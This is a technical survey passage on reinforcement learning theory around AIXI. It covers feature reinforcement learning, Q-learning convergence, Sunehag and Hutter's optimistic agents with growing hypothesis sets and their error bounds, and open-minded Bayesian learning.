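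Daswani and colleagues set β separately for each task after short trial runs. They used 1.5 for hQL on Tiger, 0.02 for hQL on Cheese Maze and 2 for FAhQL on Pocman. If all the rewards in a task were ten times larger, the squared errors would be a hundred times larger, and β would have to be a hundred times larger too to leave the choice of map unchanged. In effect, β is a guess at how noisy the task is, and an agent meant for unknown environments would have to make that guess itself. The 2011 agent also had two hand-set weights, but it used the same values on all four tasks.

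FAhQL has a further problem, because Q-learning with a weighted sum of features can diverge. It did not do so in these experiments.

### From Atari to learned memory

The group turned next to Atari games, where an agent needs a good state map to explore a large environment systematically, but must explore to find a good map. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, avoided this problem by giving the agent an adviser during training. The adviser estimates the value of any action by simulating the game ahead, and the agent learns a policy that it can later use without the simulations. They demonstrated the method on three games. Learning with an adviser is easier than the original problem, in which the agent has only its own history. According to Daswani's thesis, two obstacles remained for feature reinforcement learning in general: the random search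 over maps and the need to store the whole history.

Majeed and Hutter (2018) gave the Q-learning step a firmer foundation in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*. Earlier convergence proofs had mostly required the states to form an MDP. Majeed and Hutter showed that Q-learning also converges under the weaker condition from Hutter's 2014 paper, that all histories in a state have the same optimal Q-values. Different histories may then give different updates on average, but all the updates move the estimates towards the same values.

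In one of their tests, an environment accepts the right key with a probability that depends on the share of keys it has accepted so far, and Q-learning still finds the correct values. The proof assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but hQL used a constant rate. The proof also takes the map as given, so it does not show that Cost_QL would select a suitable one.

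Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) went further by doing without a state map. Their agent, AIQI, is the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of predictors, but these predict the agent's own discounted reward over a fixed number of future steps instead of the next observation. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and occasionally a random one. With suitable settings, its expected reward in the long run comes within any chosen margin of the best possible.

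The proof requires one of the predictors to be exactly right about the rewards that AIQI's own policy will bring. This condition is circular because the policy depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet it with a hypothetical oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, also at ANU, returned to Hutter's code-length cost in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). They dropped the code length of the states, because it carries no information about reward, and kept the code lengths of the rewards and the map. Their states consist of answers to yes-or-no questions about the history. In the main experiment, the agent had to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people by vaccinating or quarantining some of them. It started with 1,489 candidate questions, such as whether the infection rate in some group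 had passed a certain level, and discarded those that did not help predict rewards.

The agent learned to end outbreaks, while two older methods that build states by splitting a decision tree did not improve. But it kept vaccinating people who were already fully immune, because none of its questions covered full immunity. The designers had done much of the work of finding a state when they wrote the questions.

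Most current agents get their memory from a neural network that compresses the history into a list of numbers. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) lists recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models as the usual choices. Designers normally train the memory together with the policy, so there is no separate search over maps. Newer designs do not always perform better. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing an older recurrent network with a transformer or a state-space model lowered performance on a simulated walking robot whose observations flicker.

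Wang and colleagues tested whether the memory needs training. They froze recurrent networks at their random initial values and trained only the parts around them, which left 47% to 70% fewer parameters to train. The frozen networks could retain information over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks the agents did about as well as fully trained ones. On these tasks, a large enough random summary of the history can replace a carefully chosen state if the agent learns to use it. However, they cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting.

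## Agents that add hypotheses as they learn

hQL acts on one state map at a time and explores by taking random actions. In the same year, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, proposed a different kind of agent, which considers several explicit hypotheses about its environment and adds new ones over time. They offered it as an alternative to agents like AIXI, which weigh every computable environment at once. In their view such an ideal agent resolves most of the problems of induction that philosophers of science discuss, but it is neither practical nor a good model of how real science works.

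The 2013 agent reasons with a limited set of explicit theories. Its beliefs about all other hypotheses are implicit in the process that generates new hypotheses, which produces some more readily than others, and it stores no list of weights for them. For example, a process that usually produces short programs amounts to a belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The paper's questions are how an agent should act on a limited set of theories and what an ideal sampling process would look like.

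The definitions and theorems below come from Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 article on rationality and optimism, which combines and extends the 2013 paper and four other conference papers. The article covers acting more than sampling. In its results on growing sets, new hypotheses come from a fixed list instead of a random process.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing an action

The 2015 article splits an agent into two functions:

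a = f(G(h))

The hypothesis-generating function G takes the history h and returns a finite set of environments. The decision function f then returns an action a based only on that set. A Bayesian agent fits this scheme if G returns a single environment, the mixture updated on the history. An older algorithm called BOSS (Best of Sampled Set) is closer to the 2013 idea, because its G draws a finite sample of MDPs from a Bayesian posterior.

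Sunehag and Hutter use an optimistic f throughout. It searches for the policy π and the environment ν in the set that together promise the most reward,

max over π and ν of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of following π in ν, and takes the first action of that policy.

Classical decision theory does not allow this. In its betting version, an agent accepts a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet, and with a few other axioms this forces the agent to use a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter weaken the axiom so that an agent must accept at least one side of every bet but may accept both. They prove that such an agent behaves as if it had a set of distributions and accepted any bet that looks favourable under at least one of them. Critics usually object that an opponent could then offer a combination of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. Sunehag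 and Hutter reply that a learning agent takes one action at a time and may have to accept a bet to learn how it turns out.

Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that considers all values in each range equally likely expects 0.75 from the first and 0.525 from the second, so it takes the first. An optimist takes the second, because it might return 0.85. But an optimist would never try an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, because even 0.3 is less than it can get elsewhere. Some algorithms try such options during special exploration phases, because they look for whatever is most uncertain. Sunehag and Hutter call this irrational, and their examples of such algorithms include MERL, which they had developed with Tor Lattimore.

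### Why optimism makes an agent explore

In one of the article's examples, an agent stands at the first of six positions in a row. Staying there gives a reward of 0, and each of the next four positions gives −1. The last position gives 1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other. With γ = 0.9, walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the first hypothesis is true and about −6.1, including the walk back, if the second is true. An agent that gives both hypotheses equal weight averages these to −1.5, so it never leaves the first position and never learns which hypothesis is true. An optimistic agent walks to the end to find out.

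In deterministic environments, optimism also limits how long the agent can go wrong. Sunehag and Hutter's 2014 paper on optimism as a human bias, *A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition*, explains that an agent acting on an optimistic hypothesis is well rewarded if nothing contradicts the hypothesis, even if it is wrong. The agent gets exactly the rewards that the hypothesis predicted. If the true environment is in the agent's set of hypotheses, those rewards are at least as high as the best the true environment can offer.

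Serious losses can therefore occur only shortly before a contradiction, and every contradiction removes at least one environment. Suppose that the set has M environments, including the true one, and count a step as an error if the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best policy from there on. The number of errors is then at most

(M − 1) · ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

The second factor is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε in total. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 46, so an agent with a set of 1,001 environments makes at most about 46,000 errors.

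### When to add a hypothesis

An agent that starts with a few hypotheses may lack the true one, so it needs a rule for adding more. Sunehag and Hutter state their rule for an agent that considers only the next reward (γ = 0). They call a step a point of ε-inconfidence if two environments in the current set give values that differ by more than ε for the action the agent is about to take. The agent can count these points without knowing the true environment, which it would need to know to count its errors.

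The designer chooses a budget N(t) that grows without limit. At step t, G adds the next environment on the list if there have been fewer than N(t) points of inconfidence so far. Otherwise it adds nothing, so that the agent resolves its existing disagreements before taking on new ones.

Here is a small example with three actions, fixed rewards and ε = 0. The budget is √t, rounded down.

| Hypothesis | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
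|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 (true) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent starts with hypotheses 1 and 2.

| Step | Hypotheses in use | Action | Reward | Inconfident? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | A | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | C | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | C | 0.8 | No | No |

At step 1, the agent optimistically chooses B because hypothesis 1 predicts a reward of 0.9. The actual reward of 0.2 rules that hypothesis out. The agent then wrongly settles on A with complete confidence. Hypothesis 2 is correct about A and B but wrong about C, and taking A again will never reveal the error. One point of inconfidence has used up the budget of 1, so no new hypothesis is added until step 4, when the budget rises to 2. Hypothesis 3 then predicts 0.8 for C, and the agent tries it. Another hypothesis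 is added at step 9 because the agent cannot know that it already has the true one.

### The guarantees for growing sets

Theorem 45 covers deterministic environments. It assumes that the true environment is on a countable list and that the agent drops every environment that its history contradicts. The agent then makes at most C errors plus one for each point of inconfidence, where C is the number of steps before the true environment enters. Under the same assumptions, the agent eventually considers every environment on the list. In the example, the agent makes three errors, there are two points of inconfidence, and hypothesis 3 enters after three steps.

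If the agent also holds back a new environment whenever more than N(t) have already entered, where N(t)/t tends to 0, the share of steps that are errors goes to zero. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality. Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI lacks it for the class of all computable environments.

A slower-growing budget allows less inconfidence but delays environments further down the list. With N(t) = √t and this condition, a million steps allow only about 1,000 points of inconfidence, but the 1,001st environment cannot enter before step 1,000,000. If that environment is the true one, the agent may have been wrong until then. With a logarithmic budget, the same environment would have to wait about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The order of the list therefore matters as much as the weights do in AIXI.

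If the agent also takes later rewards into account, a new environment can change its plan before any contradiction occurs. Each environment added after the true one can then cause up to twice as many errors as a contradiction can in a fixed set. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is up to about 92 errors.

Theorem 46 covers stochastic environments, where a single observation rarely refutes a hypothesis. The agent never drops an environment. Instead, the theorem requires that any event with probability zero under an environment on the list also has probability zero in the true environment. This requirement is stronger than it seems. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time in the long run, the hypothesis that it is fair fails the requirement, because it gives that frequency probability zero. The natural candidates for the list are mixtures that each give some weight to the truth. The theorem also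 requires that, after any history, the highest expected reward achievable in some environment on the list is at least as high as in the true environment.

Under these conditions, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the predictions of all the environments in any finite set converge along the path the agent follows. Each set therefore causes only finitely many points of inconfidence, and every environment on the list eventually enters. The number of errors again exceeds the number of points of inconfidence by at most a constant. But the disagreement after each addition can last arbitrarily long, so no choice of budget guarantees that the error rate goes to zero.

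Dropping implausible environments would help, but it risks dropping the true one. For a fixed set of M stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that drops any environment whose probability for the history falls below a fraction z of the highest. The chance of ever dropping the true environment is at most z(M − 1). With z = 0.001, this bound is 1% for 11 environments but 100% for 1,001, where it guarantees nothing, so a fixed threshold does not suit a set that keeps growing. Sunehag and Hutter thought it more promising to drop an environment after a set number of substantial disagreements, but left this to future work.

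In 2016, Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved a stronger result for stochastic environments. According to Hutter's annotated list of publications, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, they showed that a variant of Thompson sampling approaches the best possible value on average in any countable class of environments. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. Like the 2013 agent, it acts on explicit hypotheses drawn from a much larger distribution, but it has to compute that distribution.

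### Building environments from laws

Error bounds that grow in proportion to the number of environments are of little use when there are millions of environments. In general no agent can do better, because ruling out one environment may reveal nothing about the others. Sunehag and Hutter therefore studied classes whose environments share parts, which they call laws.

A law takes the history and the next action and predicts some features of the next observation. It may leave the other features open, and it may apply only in certain situations. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws together predict every feature at every step and never contradict each other. Because of the second condition, the agent can permanently drop a law, along with every environment that uses it, after a single false prediction.

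In the article's example, the observation consists of m binary features that never change. There are 2ᵐ such environments but only 2m laws, each of which fixes one feature at 0 or 1. The new bound replaces M − 1 with the total number of laws minus the smallest number that defines an environment. For 20 features, this reduces the maximum number of contradictions from 1,048,575 to 20. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound on errors falls from about 48 million to about 920. The example only illustrates how counting laws instead of environments changes the bound, since an agent that sees all 20 features at once would know the environment after one step.

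How much the bound improves depends on the class of environments. If no two share a law, there are as many laws as environments and the bound hardly improves. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extended the approach to stochastic laws and proposed the number of laws needed as a natural measure of a class's complexity.

State maps show why such structure matters. Turning a map into a full environment requires specifying the probability of each observation and reward for every state and action. These probabilities vary continuously, so one map gives infinitely many environments. The 2015 article covers them with finitely many small regions and treats the centre of each region as a hypothesis, but the bound then grows with the number of regions. A map with four states and two actions has at least eight unknown probabilities if the outcomes are random, and rounding eight probabilities to the nearest hundredth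 leaves about 10¹⁶ combinations.

An agent that keeps counts for each state does not have to rule these out one at a time, because each visit to a state improves its estimate for that state in every environment that shares the map. Sunehag and Hutter argue that a good bound for such classes should therefore grow with the number of states. The regret bounds for state maps described earlier do use this structure.

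### Irreversible mistakes and missing hypotheses

All these bounds compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, however bad that situation is. If action B in the example above had broken the machine, so that every later reward was 0, no action would be better than any other and the agent would make no further errors. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this and note that an agent could satisfy such a bound by destroying itself.

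No agent can avoid the problem entirely. In an example from Hutter, one action leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and the agent has no information about which is which. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment in its set, and then choose optimistically among the rest. In Hutter's example, this rule excludes both actions. It also gives little protection to an agent with only a few hypotheses, because the agent may not yet have added the one that predicts the disaster.

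Agents that aren't optimistic face this problem too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, describes how to choose actions when some may have irrevocable consequences as a big open question for learning theory. Performance guarantees usually avoid this question by assuming that the agent can recover from any short series of mistakes. The 2016 result on Thompson sampling also needs such an assumption for its regret bound.

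The agent can also fail because the truth is missing from the list. Without hypothesis 3, the agent in the example could choose A forever without meeting a contradiction. In the deterministic case, a nearly correct hypothesis is not enough. If the list contained (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) instead of hypothesis 3, the agent would try C and receive 0.8. That would contradict both the new hypothesis, which predicted 0.9, and hypothesis 2, which predicted 0.1, leaving the agent with no hypotheses. Theorem 46 allows an environment that predicts too much reward to stand in for the true one, but only if it also meets the theorem's strict condition on what it rules out.

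### New hypotheses and Bayesian learning

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem for Bayesian learners. A standard Bayesian who starts with a countable set of hypotheses, including the true one, converges to the truth with probability one. A hypothesis outside the initial set keeps probability zero whatever the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism in which the learner can add hypotheses that others propose while it is learning. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that every version of their proposal loses the guarantee of convergence, even after the learner has added the true hypothesis.

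The danger is an endless stream of hypotheses that overfit the data. Suppose a learner correctly believes that a coin is fair. After 20 flips, someone proposes the hypothesis that exactly this sequence had to occur and that from now on heads will come up 90% of the time. This hypothesis gives the 20 flips a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them about one in a million. Even if the learner assigns the new hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.1%, Bayes' rule raises that to 99.9%. Later flips will count against it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits those flips too.

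De Heide's remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for old data. The learner treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data the same probability as the learner did, so it can gain weight only by predicting later data well. In the coin example, the new hypothesis's probability stays at 0.001. This rule, together with a limit on the prior weight that new hypotheses can take, restores a version of the guarantee.

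Sunehag and Hutter's deterministic agent is safe from this failure because it does not weigh its hypotheses. A true hypothesis stays in the set however many others the agent adds. But the agent will still follow a false hypothesis that fits the past and predicts high rewards, and it has to act on that hypothesis to find out that it is false. The budget limits how often this happens.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2024), Samuel Yang-Zhao, Kee Siong Ng and Hutter let a human operator supply new models while the agent is running. The agent keeps a Bayesian mixture over the changing set of models and adjusts the weights with a variant of Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining the predictions of several experts. An operator could, for example, add a model that tracks full immunity, which Yang-Zhao and Ng's earlier epidemic agent lacked.
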